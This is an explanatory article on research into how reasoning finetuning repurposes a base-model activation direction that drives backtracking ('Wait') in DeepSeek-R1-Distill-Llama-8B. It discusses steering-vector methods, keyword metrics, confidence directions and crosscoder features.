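# How reasoning finetuning repurposes base-model features for backtracking

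## What is backtracking, and what was known about it before the study?

A language model backtracks when it abandons or re-examines a line of reasoning midway, often with the word "Wait". In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) traced part of this behaviour to a direction in the activations (the internal numbers) of Llama-3.1-8B, a model trained only to predict text. Adding that direction to the activations of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B finetuned to reason at length, makes it backtrack, but adding it to those of Llama-3.1-8B itself does not have this effect.

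Jake Ward, Chuqiao Lin, Constantin Venhoff and Neel Nanda released the paper in July 2025. It appeared at the Workshop on Actionable Interpretability at ICML 2025, a large machine-learning conference. The conference lists it under a slightly different title, *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Mechanisms in Base Models*. The work began in MATS 8.0, the eighth round of a programme in which established AI safety researchers, in this case Nanda, mentor newcomers.

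*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) includes a response in which the model DeepSeek-R1 backtracks while solving a riddle. The riddle asks what has cities without houses, forests without trees and rivers without water. The model first takes the cities literally and tries a candidate: "Maybe it's a city without residential buildings, but that doesn't fit perfectly." Then it changes course: "Wait, perhaps it refers to something that displays cities". This leads it to the answer, a map.

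The word "Wait" often accompanies backtracking, but either can occur without the other. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) also lists "Alternatively" and "Hmm" as markers of backtracking. A model can also write "Wait" and then confirm the answer it already had, which *First Try Matters* (2025) found to be the more common outcome of reflection in eight reasoning models.

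### How the models learned to reason

Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta released in 2024, is a base model, meaning it was trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. A reasoning model has been trained further, or finetuned, to write out a long chain of reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before it answers.

The Chinese company DeepSeek made its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, largely by reinforcement learning: the model attempts a problem many times, and training raises the probability of the attempts that score well. The company's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), first describes a forerunner, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had no other finetuning. For each question R1-Zero produced 16 responses. Simple rules gave each response a reward $r_i$ for a correct final answer and a correct format, and the training algorithm turned the rewards into "advantages" by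 comparing the responses with one another:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Training made responses with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. It included no worked examples of reasoning and no specific reward for self-checking. Even so, accuracy on AIME 2024, 30 problems from a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the responses grew much longer. The model almost never wrote "wait" early in training, used it occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and used it much more often after step 8,000. DeepSeek's team calls one passage, in which the model interrupts its algebra with "Wait, wait. Wait.", an "aha moment".

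DeepSeek trained R1 itself in more stages. It started with a few thousand examples of reasoning in a conversational style, then used reinforcement learning, then supervised finetuning (plain next-token prediction on chosen texts), then reinforcement learning again.

Ward and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek made from the base model Llama-3.1-8B using only supervised finetuning, with no reinforcement learning. The finetuning took two or three passes over about 800,000 samples. About 600,000 of these contain reasoning. DeepSeek sampled them from a checkpoint partway through R1's training and kept only responses with correct answers. The other 200,000 or so cover writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks. Finetuning a model on a stronger model's text in this way is called distillation. It worked well here, and the distilled model averages 50.4%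 on AIME 2024.

The distilled Llama learned to write "Wait" by imitation. The mathematics and coding samples that DeepSeek published from the training set each contain the word several times, and in *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) counted it 4.8 times per 1,000 tokens in the model's own output. In a LessWrong post about their study, Ward, Lin and colleagues introduce backtracking as an emergent behaviour of models finetuned by reinforcement learning. That description fits R1-Zero but fits the distilled Llama poorly, because the texts it was trained on demonstrated the behaviour. Imitation does not explain how the model learned *when* to write the word, and finding that out requires examining its activations.

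### Steering a model along a direction

Llama-3.1-8B and the distilled model finetuned from it are both transformers with 32 layers. A transformer keeps a long vector for every token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector and adds the result of its computation back in. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's vector into probabilities for the next token. Layer 20 can use something computed at layer 10 only through the residual stream of the current token or an earlier one, which makes the residual stream a natural place to examine and change the model's computation.

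A steering vector is a direction that an experimenter adds to the residual stream while the model is generating text. If $h$ is the residual stream at some layer, the intervention replaces it with

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the other way. The usual recipe for finding $v$ is the difference of means: average the activations over examples that show the behaviour, then subtract the average over all examples. The subtraction removes whatever the examples have in common, such as being English text about a puzzle, and leaves what sets the behaviour apart. If adding $v$ then brings the behaviour about, the direction has a causal effect on it and does not merely accompany it.

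Venhoff and colleagues applied this recipe to backtracking in June 2025. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the company Anthropic, write 500 tasks in ten categories that run from mathematical logic and spatial reasoning to lateral thinking and systems thinking. Distilled R1 models produced a reasoning trace for each task, and OpenAI's GPT-4o then cut the traces into pieces, mostly single sentences, and gave each piece one of six labels:

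- initializing: restating the task and giving first thoughts
- deduction: drawing a conclusion from the current approach
- adding knowledge: bringing in recalled facts
- example testing: trying a case against the current idea
- uncertainty estimation: stating how unsure the model is
- backtracking: deciding to change the approach

In the riddle, GPT-4o labelled the sentence about a city without residential buildings as example testing and the sentence that begins with "Wait" as backtracking.

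Venhoff and colleagues compared five distilled models with five baseline models on 100 of the tasks. The distilled models wrote almost twice as much, 27.6 sentences per response against 14.4, and a larger share of those sentences was backtracking, uncertainty estimation or example testing. Initializing and deduction took up similar shares in both groups. However, nearly all the baselines were instruction-tuned, meaning already finetuned to answer requests, so the comparison doesn't isolate what finetuning adds to a base model. For the distilled Llama, the baseline was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat assistant, rather than the base model from which DeepSeek started.

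To compute the vectors, Venhoff and colleagues took activations from the labelled stretch of text and the token just before it, up to ten tokens in all. They wanted to capture both the moment the model starts a behaviour and the behaviour itself. This gave one candidate vector per behaviour and layer, which they rescaled to the length of the average activation at that layer.

They then had to choose a layer. Adding every candidate at every layer and rerunning the model would have been expensive, so they used a linear shortcut called attribution patching. It estimates how far a candidate $u$ would shift the next-token prediction from the gradient alone:

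$$\Delta L \approx u^{T} \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

Here $a$ is the activation just before the labelled stretch, and $L$ measures the change in the model's predicted probabilities. In the distilled Llama, layer 12 was the best layer for backtracking and for the three other behaviours Venhoff and colleagues steered. The earliest layers also scored high, but they excluded these because the vectors there closely resembled the model's representations of individual tokens. Such vectors might do little more than inject a word.

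On 50 tasks not used to compute the vectors, adding the backtracking vector made the distilled models backtrack more, and subtracting it made them backtrack less. This held for the Llama model and for two distilled models built on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. The vectors for backtracking and uncertainty pointed in moderately similar directions, which suggests the two may be related, since uncertainty about an approach is a reason to abandon it.

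Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o sometimes mislabelled sentences and that they did not test any model trained directly with reinforcement learning. A more important limit for explaining where backtracking comes from is that every activation they used came from a model that had already been through reasoning finetuning. Their result establishes that the finetuned model has a direction that controls backtracking, but not whether finetuning created that direction or the base model already had it.

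### Does backtracking explain the gain in accuracy?

People are interested in backtracking partly because they believe it makes models better at reasoning. Ward and colleagues write that backtracking "accounts for a substantial fraction of the accuracy gap" between a reasoning model and the base model it was made from. They cite *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) for this claim, but the experiment in that paper measured something else.

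Muennighoff and colleagues looked for the simplest way to build a reasoning model. They made s1-32B by finetuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on only 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Google model, which took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. During generation, they used a technique called budget forcing. When the model is about to end its reasoning, the software blocks the end marker and appends "Wait", so the model keeps reasoning. In their showcase example, s1-32B first counts two r's in "raspberry". After "Wait" is appended, it recounts and gets three.

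| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before finetuning | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1-32B, without budget forcing | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| s1-32B, with budget forcing | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

MATH500 is a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 doctoral-level science questions. On AIME, the finetuned model solved seven more problems out of 30 than it had before finetuning, without any appended "Wait". With budget forcing, it solved another two.

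Muennighoff and colleagues separately tested the effect of the word "Wait" itself. They twice kept the model from ending its reasoning and compared different strings inserted in place of the ending. With "Wait", AIME accuracy rose from 50.0% to 53.3%, a difference of one problem, and MATH500 accuracy stayed at 93.0%. GPQA accuracy rose by two points, the same increase as with "Hmm" or "Alternatively".

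None of this shows how much of the original gap is due to backtracking. Muennighoff and colleagues did not stop the finetuned model from backtracking to see how many of the seven problems it lost. Appending "Wait" after the model has finished also differs from the model writing it on its own, mid-argument. The gain of seven problems may well come partly from backtracking that s1-32B learned from the Google traces, but it may equally come from better first attempts. One result in the same paper even points away from backtracking as the cause. When Muennighoff and colleagues resampled responses until they fitted under a length limit, tighter limits gave *higher* accuracy. They guess that long responses tend to be the ones where the model went wrong and had to backtrack. If so, backtracking is often a sign that the model has made a mistake, whether or not it also helps correct it.

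Later attempts to improve accuracy by appending "Wait" have had little success. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, tried it on R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a larger model in the same series as the distilled Llama. Its AIME score stayed at 77.8% after one "Wait" and after two, and it repeated its previous answer about 98% of the time. The s1 model's score rose with the fourth "Wait" and fell with the fifth, as it switched back and forth on a single problem. *Budget Internalization* (2026) reports a similar result for a newer and smaller model, a version of Qwen3.5-4B trained to reason within a fixed token budget. Appending "Wait" made it use more tokens without restoring the gains that longer reasoning normally brings.

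The evidence hardest to reconcile with the claim comes from Kou and colleagues, who examined 18 models trained by reinforcement learning directly from base models that did not use "wait". Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, yet 17 of the 18 models still almost never used the word. Other openers such as "hmm" and "hold on" did not replace it. These results call for some caution, since at least one base model scored very low partly because the prompt format did not suit it, and counting words can miss changes of course that carry no marker. Still, a model can evidently become much more accurate without repeatedly writing "Wait". How much backtracking contributes to the distilled Llama's gain has not been measured.

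The July 2025 finding concerns where the behaviour comes from and does not depend on that share. Ward and colleagues noted in their post that reasoning models write "Wait" a lot and asked, "How did they learn to do this?" In R1-Zero, the word was almost absent and then suddenly became common, as if the behaviour were new, but DeepSeek also acknowledged in its report that the base model had seen a significant amount of reasoning text in pretraining. Muennighoff and colleagues finetuned their own model on a thousand examples, which seem too few to teach reasoning from scratch. They hypothesised that finetuning only activates an ability the model already has.

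Kou and colleagues have since shown that models usually learn the word itself from the finetuning data. Of 14 models finetuned on reasoning traces, 13 began using it although their base models did not. A model also needs some internal signal for when to use the word. Finetuning might build that signal from scratch, or it might attach the word to something the base model already computed.

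## How was a backtracking direction found in the base model, and what did it do?

To find out whether the signal for backtracking existed before finetuning, Ward and colleagues used the difference-of-means method of Venhoff and colleagues, but they took activations from a point in the text before the backtracking starts, and from the base model as well as the reasoning model.

### From reasoning traces to a vector

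According to the paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 300 prompts in ten categories, the distilled Llama produced a reasoning trace for each, and GPT-4o labelled the sentences as backtracking or not. In their LessWrong post, however, Ward and colleagues say the traces came from DeepSeek-R1, the much larger teacher model. The discrepancy matters little for the base model, which didn't write the traces in either case, but it leaves unclear whether the reasoning model was processing text it had written.

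For each backtracking sentence, the activations come from a window about 13 to 8 tokens before it begins. (The post describes five tokens, starting 12 tokens before.) The window usually covers the start of the preceding sentence. In the riddle about the map, it would fall roughly on the words "city without residential buildings", before both "Wait" and the remark that the idea doesn't fit.

This placement guards against finding a vector that merely injects the word "Wait". In these transformers, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so activations 12 tokens before a "Wait" can't contain information from it. They can only reflect the text so far, including any hint that the current approach is going badly.

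The base model does not write traces of this kind on its own, so Ward and colleagues ran the finished traces through it and recorded its activations at layer 10. They ran the same traces through the reasoning model. Because both models processed identical text, any difference between the two resulting vectors comes from the models' weights.

For each model, the steering vector is

$$v = \text{MeanAct}(D_+) - \text{MeanAct}(D)$$

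where

$$\text{MeanAct}(D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i} \frac{1}{|S_i|} \sum_{s \in S_i} A(p_i)[s]$$

$D$ is the full set of examples, and $D_+$ is the subset that GPT-4o labelled as backtracking. For the $i$-th example, $p_i$ is the text, $S_i$ is the set of token positions in the window, and $A(p_i)[s]$ is the residual stream at position $s$. The inner sum averages over the window and the outer sum over the examples.

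A small case with invented numbers shows what the subtraction does. Suppose the residual stream held two numbers per token instead of 4,096, and five windows had these average activations:

- before backtracking: (3, 4) and (5, 4)
- elsewhere: (3, 1), (5, 0) and (4, 2)

The backtracking windows average (4, 4) and all five windows average (4, 2.2), so $v$ = (0, 1.8). The first number varies a good deal, but its average is the same in both groups, so it cancels. Steering with a strength of 1.5 would move an activation of (5, 1) to (5, 3.7), close to the second number's average of 4 before backtracking.

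Venhoff and colleagues describe subtracting the average of all windows, rather than of the ordinary ones alone, as a common shortcut when there are no matched pairs, such as the same passage with and without the behaviour. This shortens the vector without changing its direction. In the invented case, the averages of the two groups differ by (0, 3), and $v$ is three-fifths of that because three of the five windows are ordinary. Backtracking is rare in real traces, so the vector is only slightly shorter there.

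### What steering did to each model

Ward and colleagues scored the steered text by its share of backtracking keywords:

$$b = \frac{\text{number of words that are "wait" or "hmm"}}{\text{number of words in the trace}}$$

The researchers chose the token offset by steering the reasoning model with its own vectors, computed at different distances from the backtracking sentence and added at different magnitudes. At an offset of −12 and a magnitude of 12, 52.4% of the output words were keywords, compared with 10.3% at offset 0. In this model's ordinary output, Kou and colleagues counted 4.8 per 1,000 tokens, or about 0.5%.

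With the offset fixed, the vectors from the two models turned out to have a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\| \, \|v\|}$$

In the invented example, a base-derived vector of (1.0, 1.1) would have a cosine similarity of 0.74 to the reasoning-derived (0, 1.8). Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions nearly always score within a few hundredths of zero, so 0.74 is not due to chance. But it corresponds to an angle of about 42 degrees, so the LessWrong post's phrase "nearly identical" is too strong. Some resemblance was also to be expected, since the distilled model started as a copy of the base model and both processed the same text.

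The stronger evidence comes from adding each vector to each model. Adding the base-derived vector to the reasoning model made it write backtracking keywords about as readily as adding the reasoning-derived vector did. Neither vector had this effect on the base model.

Other models produced the traces and labels used to find the base-derived vector, but the activations in it come entirely from weights that reasoning finetuning never changed. Llama-3.1-8B's layer-10 activations must therefore already differ between passages that lead up to backtracking and passages that don't. The reasoning-derived vector works in the finetuned model but produced no backtracking keywords in the base model, which rules out the explanation that the base model only needed a better vector to backtrack.

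Ward and colleagues computed both kinds of vector at all 32 layers and found that both worked best around layer 10, close to the layer 12 that Venhoff and colleagues had chosen by attribution patching. Vectors from later layers had less effect, although they more directly raise the probability of words such as "wait".

A large enough push in any direction might disturb a model into writing "Wait", so Ward and colleagues compared the base-derived vector with five other interventions on the reasoning model:

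- overall mean: adding the average activation
- noise: adding random Gaussian numbers
- self-amplification: adding a multiple of each activation to itself
- deduction: adding a steering vector computed from sentences labelled as deduction
- initializing: adding a steering vector computed from sentences that set up the problem

The backtracking vector clearly outperformed all five. The deduction and initializing vectors are the most informative comparisons because they were computed by the same kind of averaging over the same kind of data, and differ mainly in the behaviour they target. The five do not include a vector for uncertainty estimation, which would have been a harder test because Venhoff and colleagues found that it points partly in the same direction as the backtracking vector.

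Random noise also made the model write "Wait" more often. The paper calls this effect "nontrivial" and says that, anecdotally, the text stayed coherent and backtracked more. The post describes the effect as slight and much smaller than the steering vector's. So most, but not all, of the rise in keywords depends on this particular direction.

The strength of the steering changes the kind of text the model produces. In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, the reasoning model is factoring 1011. Without steering, it works straight through. Under moderate steering, it interrupts itself with "Hmm" and "Wait" and correctly notes that 1011 divided by 3 is 337. Under strong steering, it gets stuck in a loop.

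### How well does the keyword count measure backtracking?

Ward and colleagues checked the keywords against GPT-4o's labels on text generated at four steering strengths. Precision is the share of sentences with a keyword that GPT-4o also labeled as backtracking. Recall is the share of sentences GPT-4o labeled as backtracking that contain a keyword. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

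| Steering strength | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.4% | 64.9% | 64.1% |
| 4 | 62.5% | 66.7% | 64.5% |
| 8 | 48.1% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| 12 | 47.7% | 62.9% | 54.2% |

Backtracking occurred in fewer than 2% of sentences on average. If GPT-4o found backtracking in 20 of 1,000 sentences, then based on the figures without steering, the keyword would catch 13 of them, miss 7 and flag 7 or 8 sentences that GPT-4o labelled as something else. This is far better than chance, since only about 2% of sentences picked at random would be backtracking. The keyword is still a rough measure, and its precision is worst at the strengths where steering has its largest effect.

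GPT-4o's labels also contain errors. When Ward and colleagues read the keyword sentences themselves, they judged about 83% to be real backtracking. Some of the gap between their count and GPT-4o's arose because GPT-4o had labeled backtracking sentences as something else, such as uncertainty estimation. The 83% is a precision, and they give no recall from their own reading, so it doesn't show how much backtracking happens without the keyword. Their judgments may also be biased, since they knew what they hoped to find.

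Errors in GPT-4o's labels also affect the steering vector, because those labels determine which windows count as backtracking. Random errors would mostly shorten the vector without changing its direction, but systematic errors, such as regularly labeling hesitant backtracking as uncertainty, would change the direction.

The keywords also vary within the study. The formula for $b$ counts "wait" and "hmm", while the check against GPT-4o searched only for "wait". Ward and colleagues' workshop poster also lists "but". The check works sentence by sentence, so a sentence that repeats "wait" thirty times is one item there but adds thirty keywords to $b$, which counts words.

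The backtracking sentence in the map riddle has 15 words, one of which is "Wait", so a trace made up entirely of such sentences would score about 7%. Text that scores 52.4% has, on average, less than one other word for each keyword, so it is a loop with no room to state an idea, find fault with it and propose another. Even the 10.3% at offset 0 is more than continuous backtracking of the riddle's kind would produce, although an average over traces can hide a mixture of loops and ordinary text. The sweep therefore ranks the offsets by how strongly the resulting vector drives the model towards the keywords. It does not identify the setting that gives the most useful reconsideration, which probably lies at a much lower strength.

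*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that "Wait" often produces false positives in searches for self-reflection, even when models write it at ordinary rates. Kou and colleagues found an example in a version of the open model OLMo-3 trained with reinforcement learning. The model wrote "Wait, 2 is 2/1.", which restates a correct value without revising anything.

The opposite error, missing backtracking that uses other words, matters for the claim about the base model. The risk looks small for distilled models. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) describes a search for self-reflection with 17 terms, including "recheck", "rethink", "reconsider" and "try again". In a test on the smallest distilled Qwen model, "wait" accounted for about 97% of the instances found. However, that model had learned its phrasing from R1, and other models use different wording. Kou and colleagues measured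 OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, which Nvidia also finetuned on R1's responses, and found that it writes "wait" only 0.2 times per 1,000 tokens but opens sentences with "but" 98.3 times.

Llama-3.1-8B was never finetuned on R1's phrasing, so steering could lead it to backtrack with phrases like "But that can't be right" or "Let me try another way", which would score zero on the keyword metric. Ward and colleagues state that the base model "never exhibits backtracking behavior", but the metric supports only the claim that it doesn't start writing the keywords. The difference matters because, if the steered base model reconsiders in other words, finetuning changed how the model expresses a behaviour it already had. If it doesn't reconsider at all, finetuning repurposed an existing signal by connecting it to a new behaviour.

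Someone would have to read the steered base model's output to settle this. Another language model could mislabel it. Kou and colleagues compared two automated judges with a panel of experts on 60 sentences from OLMo-3. By the experts' labels, the share of sentences that revise something rose from 1.3% to 15.9% over reinforcement learning. By the labels of one judge, a fairly small Qwen model, it fell from 26.0% to 12.9%, while the other judge agreed closely with the experts.

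### Does the direction cause backtracking?

The vectors come from positions before the backtracking, which excludes the trivial case of copying the word "Wait" and makes a causal role possible. Ward and colleagues argue that this timing makes the directions likely to be causally relevant to the model's decision to backtrack, but the order of events doesn't establish that. A difficult step in the problem could shift the activations along $v$ and separately lead the model to write "Wait" a dozen tokens later, without the shift causing the word.

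Steering provides causal evidence. Adding $v$ to the reasoning model makes "Wait" more frequent, and the comparison interventions show that most of this effect depends on the direction of $v$. The base and reasoning models share an architecture and receive the same addition, so their different responses must come from finetuning's changes to the weights.

What steering cannot establish is that the model relies on this direction when nobody is steering it. A strong artificial push may trigger a behaviour that normally has other triggers. The natural test is to take the direction away, either by subtracting $v$ or by removing whatever part of each activation lies along it:

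$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}$$

where $\hat{v}$ is $v$ rescaled to length 1. If "Wait" then became rarer in ordinary traces, the direction would be part of the normal mechanism. Ward and colleagues do not report such a test for the base-derived vector. Venhoff and colleagues did subtract their own backtracking vector, and backtracking fell, but they had computed it from a reasoning model and partly from the backtracking text itself. Nor can one assume that the result carries over from a reasoning-derived vector to a base-derived one. At a cosine similarity of 0.74, only about 55% of the squared length of one vector lies along the other ($0.74^2 \approx 0.55$), and the part that controls natural backtracking could be in the remainder.

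Ward and colleagues also don't report whether steering changed the number of problems the model solved. Producing "Wait" more often could correct more mistakes, lead the model to abandon correct answers, or just lengthen the trace. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, measured these effects for a different direction, derived from three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models' stated confidence in their answers. Steering towards confidence partway through a trace shortened it by about 1,300 tokens and removed about four restatements of an answer. Steering the other way added about 2,500 tokens and nearly five restatements. Accuracy changed little in either direction. One likely reason is that 84% to 89% of the unsteered traces contained only one distinct answer, which the model proposed between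 five and nine times on average. Most of the rechecking returned to the same answer, so adding or removing some of it was unlikely to change the result. The distilled Llama is smaller and weaker and makes more mistakes that rechecking could catch, so moderate steering might help or hurt its accuracy.

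## What does the direction represent?

Ward and colleagues do not know what the direction represents. Their workshop poster has a panel headed "Interpreting the steering directions (is hard!)". They tested which words the direction promotes in the output and where it appears in ordinary reasoning traces. The results rule out some simple interpretations but do not establish what it represents. Given these results and later studies, the direction most likely mixes several signals, probably including uncertainty.

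### Does the vector simply favour the word "Wait"?

At the end of a transformer, an output matrix $W_U$ turns the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit makes a token more probable. Layers only add to the residual stream, so a vector inserted at layer 10 is still part of the sum at the end. It could therefore raise the logit of "Wait" directly, with no help from the layers in between. The logit lens checks for this by multiplying the vector itself by the output matrix. Ward and colleagues then averaged over the backtracking words:

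$$s(v) = (W_U v) \cdot \frac{a}{\|a\|_1}$$

The product $W_U v$ gives the amount $v$ adds to each token's logit. The mask $a$ is 1 for every token that contains "wait" or "but" and 0 for the rest, so $\|a\|_1$ is the number of matching tokens. If only two tokens matched, and $v$ raised one logit by 3 and the other by 1, the score would be 2.

The base-derived vector from layer 10 had no significant positive score for directly favouring the keywords, so its effect on the reasoning model must come from what later layers compute from it. Vectors from later layers did favour the keywords directly but steered less well, which is the opposite of what we would expect if steering worked by directly boosting those words.

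If the mask includes every token that contains "but", it also covers tokens such as "button" and "attribute". These would pull the average towards zero and could hide a modest boost to "Wait", but not a large one, since the later vectors did have a detectable effect on the average.

The logit lens also does not measure the effect of the more than 20 layers after layer 10. A signal as shallow as "a contrasting word is due soon" would pass the test if a later layer turned it into "Wait". Ward and colleagues conclude that the vector captures "a more abstract concept". This is plausible, but the test does not establish it. They report the score only for the keywords and do not list the words the vector favours most, which might have hinted at its meaning.

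### Does the direction mark backtracking in ordinary text?

For the other test, Ward and colleagues left the model unsteered and used the vector as a probe. At each token they measured how far the activation leaned towards $v$, compared with the average activation $\bar{h}$:

$$p = (h - \bar{h}) \cdot v$$

In the traces Ward and colleagues examined, the direction did not behave like a trigger for backtracking. Earlier research had traced chat models' refusals to a single direction, which gave some reason to hope for a similar trigger here. A trigger would make the projection $p$ high shortly before each "Wait" and low elsewhere. Instead, $p$ was positive in many places throughout the text, including some where no backtracking followed, and backtracking also occurred where the direction was absent. One of these traces was about an ant walking along the edges of a cube.

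The wide spread is less surprising than Ward and colleagues suggest. Subtracting the average centres the projections near zero for almost any direction, so a large share of tokens will be positive whatever the direction means. The false alarms are also weak evidence that the direction predicts backtracking poorly, because backtracking is so rare. If the projection were high before 80% of backtracking sentences and 20% of others, then in 1,000 sentences, 20 of them backtracking, it would be high before 16 backtracking sentences and 196 others. This signal would look useless when highlighted on a page, but it would be quite informative. Ward and colleagues give no figures for the overlap, so the direction could be a poor predictor or a fairly good one.

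Backtracking without the direction is harder to explain away. The model must have other routes to "Wait", and Ward and colleagues suggest that the direction is "one of several heuristics" that trigger it. They add that steering works at moderate strengths but not at small ones, as one might expect if several signals normally add up and a single one has to be pushed unusually far. Their sweep with the reasoning-derived vector, at an offset of −12, shows the pattern:

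| Magnitude | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of keywords | 0.7% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 5.3% | 14.8% | 34.0% | 52.4% |

On this curve, the odds of a keyword (keywords divided by other words) roughly triple at each step between magnitudes 2 and 10. A single signal that added a fixed amount to the logit of "Wait" per unit of steering would produce the same pattern, and its early effect would be hard to see because the word starts out so rare. The curve is therefore not evidence for several signals over one. The flat first step is the only possible sign of a threshold.

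### Is it uncertainty?

If the direction represents a single concept, uncertainty is the obvious candidate. Ward, Lin and colleagues describe their investigations of this possibility as "inconclusive", but don't say what they did.

The published examples give mixed evidence on whether the direction represents doubt. Under strong steering, the attempt to factor 1011 opens with "Okay, I'm getting confused." In one of the traces used to illustrate the method, the text before "Wait" begins with "Perhaps". In another, the model writes a plan to subtract a cylinder's volume from a cube's without any hedging, followed by "But wait" and a question about whether the hole lies entirely within the cube. However, a model may represent doubt internally before expressing it in the text.

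The best evidence that internal uncertainty can drive backtracking comes from Cheng and colleagues, whose confidence direction could shorten or lengthen reasoning traces. Each time a model proposed an answer, they appended an unfinished sentence about its confidence on a scale from 0 to 9 and calculated the expected value from the probabilities of the digits. They then subtracted the average activation in low-confidence cases from the average in high-confidence cases to get the direction. For comparison, they computed a commitment direction from the difference between a trace's final proposal, after which the model stops, and its earlier ones.

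They then steered each model at a single token, once forward and once backward along each direction, and measured the difference between the two results. The table gives this difference in percentage points for the probability that the next word is a backtracking word, and in points on the 0-to-9 scale for stated confidence.

| Model | Backtracking: confidence direction | Backtracking: commitment direction | Stated confidence: confidence direction | Stated confidence: commitment direction |
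|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 58.5 | 55.6 | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 64.5 | 64.1 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 74.4 | 81.4 | 6.1 | 0.6 |

The confidence direction controls backtracking about as well as a direction fitted to backtracking itself, while the commitment direction barely changes stated confidence. We would expect this if the decision to stop or continue depends on confidence. To check that the confidence direction did not just measure how far the trace had progressed, Cheng and colleagues fitted a new direction on high- and low-confidence cases matched by position. It kept about 89% of the effect on backtracking.

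The confidence and commitment directions are almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.028 in the relevant layers. They also differ under the logit lens in Olmo, where the confidence direction favours words such as "flawless" at one end and "questionable" at the other, while the reversed commitment direction favours "However" and "But". The layer-10 vector from Llama resembles the confidence direction in that it steers backtracking without favouring the keywords, but this resemblance is weak because directions for many other concepts could share it.

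Cheng and colleagues tested no base models and did not compare their direction with the base-derived vector. The backtracking they studied was mostly rechecking an answer the model had already proposed. The vector from Llama comes from sentences that GPT-4o labelled as a change of approach, often in the middle of an argument, when the model may not yet have an answer to be confident about.

The link between confidence and stopping was also weakest in the distilled model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which is the most similar to the distilled Llama. Without steering, the correlation between the activation's projection onto the confidence direction and commitment was 0.49 in Olmo, 0.64 in Qwen 3 and zero in R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. In the distilled model, the projection still correlated with the probability of a backtracking word, at −0.46. So uncertainty probably contributes to "Wait" in distilled models,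 but whether Llama's layer-10 direction represents uncertainty remains untested.

### Is it a bundle of signals?

The way Ward and colleagues computed the vector makes a mixture likely from the start. Suppose an activation is approximately a constant plus a sum of features, where feature $j$ has direction $d_j$ and strength $f_j$. Taking the difference of means then gives

$$v \approx \sum_j \left(\bar{f}_j^{\,+} - \bar{f}_j\right) d_j$$

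where $\bar{f}_j^{\,+}$ is the feature's average strength before backtracking and $\bar{f}_j$ its average over all windows. Every feature that tends to be stronger or weaker before backtracking enters the vector in proportion to the difference. The vector would stand for a single concept only if the other differences were close to zero.

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to find such features by breaking activations into a few active features at a time. A crosscoder does this for two models at once, so researchers can separate the features the models share from those found in only one. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) trained a crosscoder on Llama-3.1-8B and the distilled Llama.

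The crosscoder had 32,768 features, learned from the residual stream after layer 15. For each feature, Troitskii and colleagues estimated how much the probability of "wait" would fall if they set the feature to zero at the token just before the word. They used a gradient approximation similar to attribution patching and averaged the results over 620 traces. They kept the 50 features that most promoted "wait" and the 50 that most suppressed it.

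Troitskii and colleagues found "a significant number" of features shared with the base model in both groups, as expected, since most features in the crosscoder are shared. None of the 50 promoting features belonged to the base model alone. The suppressing group contained some base-only features and, more surprisingly, a larger number that only the finetuned model has. Finetuning apparently gave the model new ways to suppress "wait" as well as to produce it. The researchers warn that their method sometimes assigns features to the wrong category.

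They then steered the reasoning model with each of the 100 features, at ten strengths, on a problem about finding three primes that sum to 100. Steering with many of the promoting features quickly produced "WaitWait" and nothing useful, and reversing the direction made "Wait" disappear. Troitskii and colleagues guess that these features contribute directly to producing the word. The suppressing features had more varied effects. The model returned to its initial approach, repeated that it didn't know, or recalled irrelevant facts. Steering with some features ended the reasoning in one direction and prolonged it in the other.

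A follow-up experiment on 100 MATH500 problems measured accuracy while steering four features over the first 100 tokens. The model solved 81 problems without steering and between 79 and 84 with each of the three suppressing features. With the one promoting feature, it solved 61, although its responses became 45% longer. One feature at one strength is limited evidence, but steering towards "wait" evidently does not necessarily improve reasoning.

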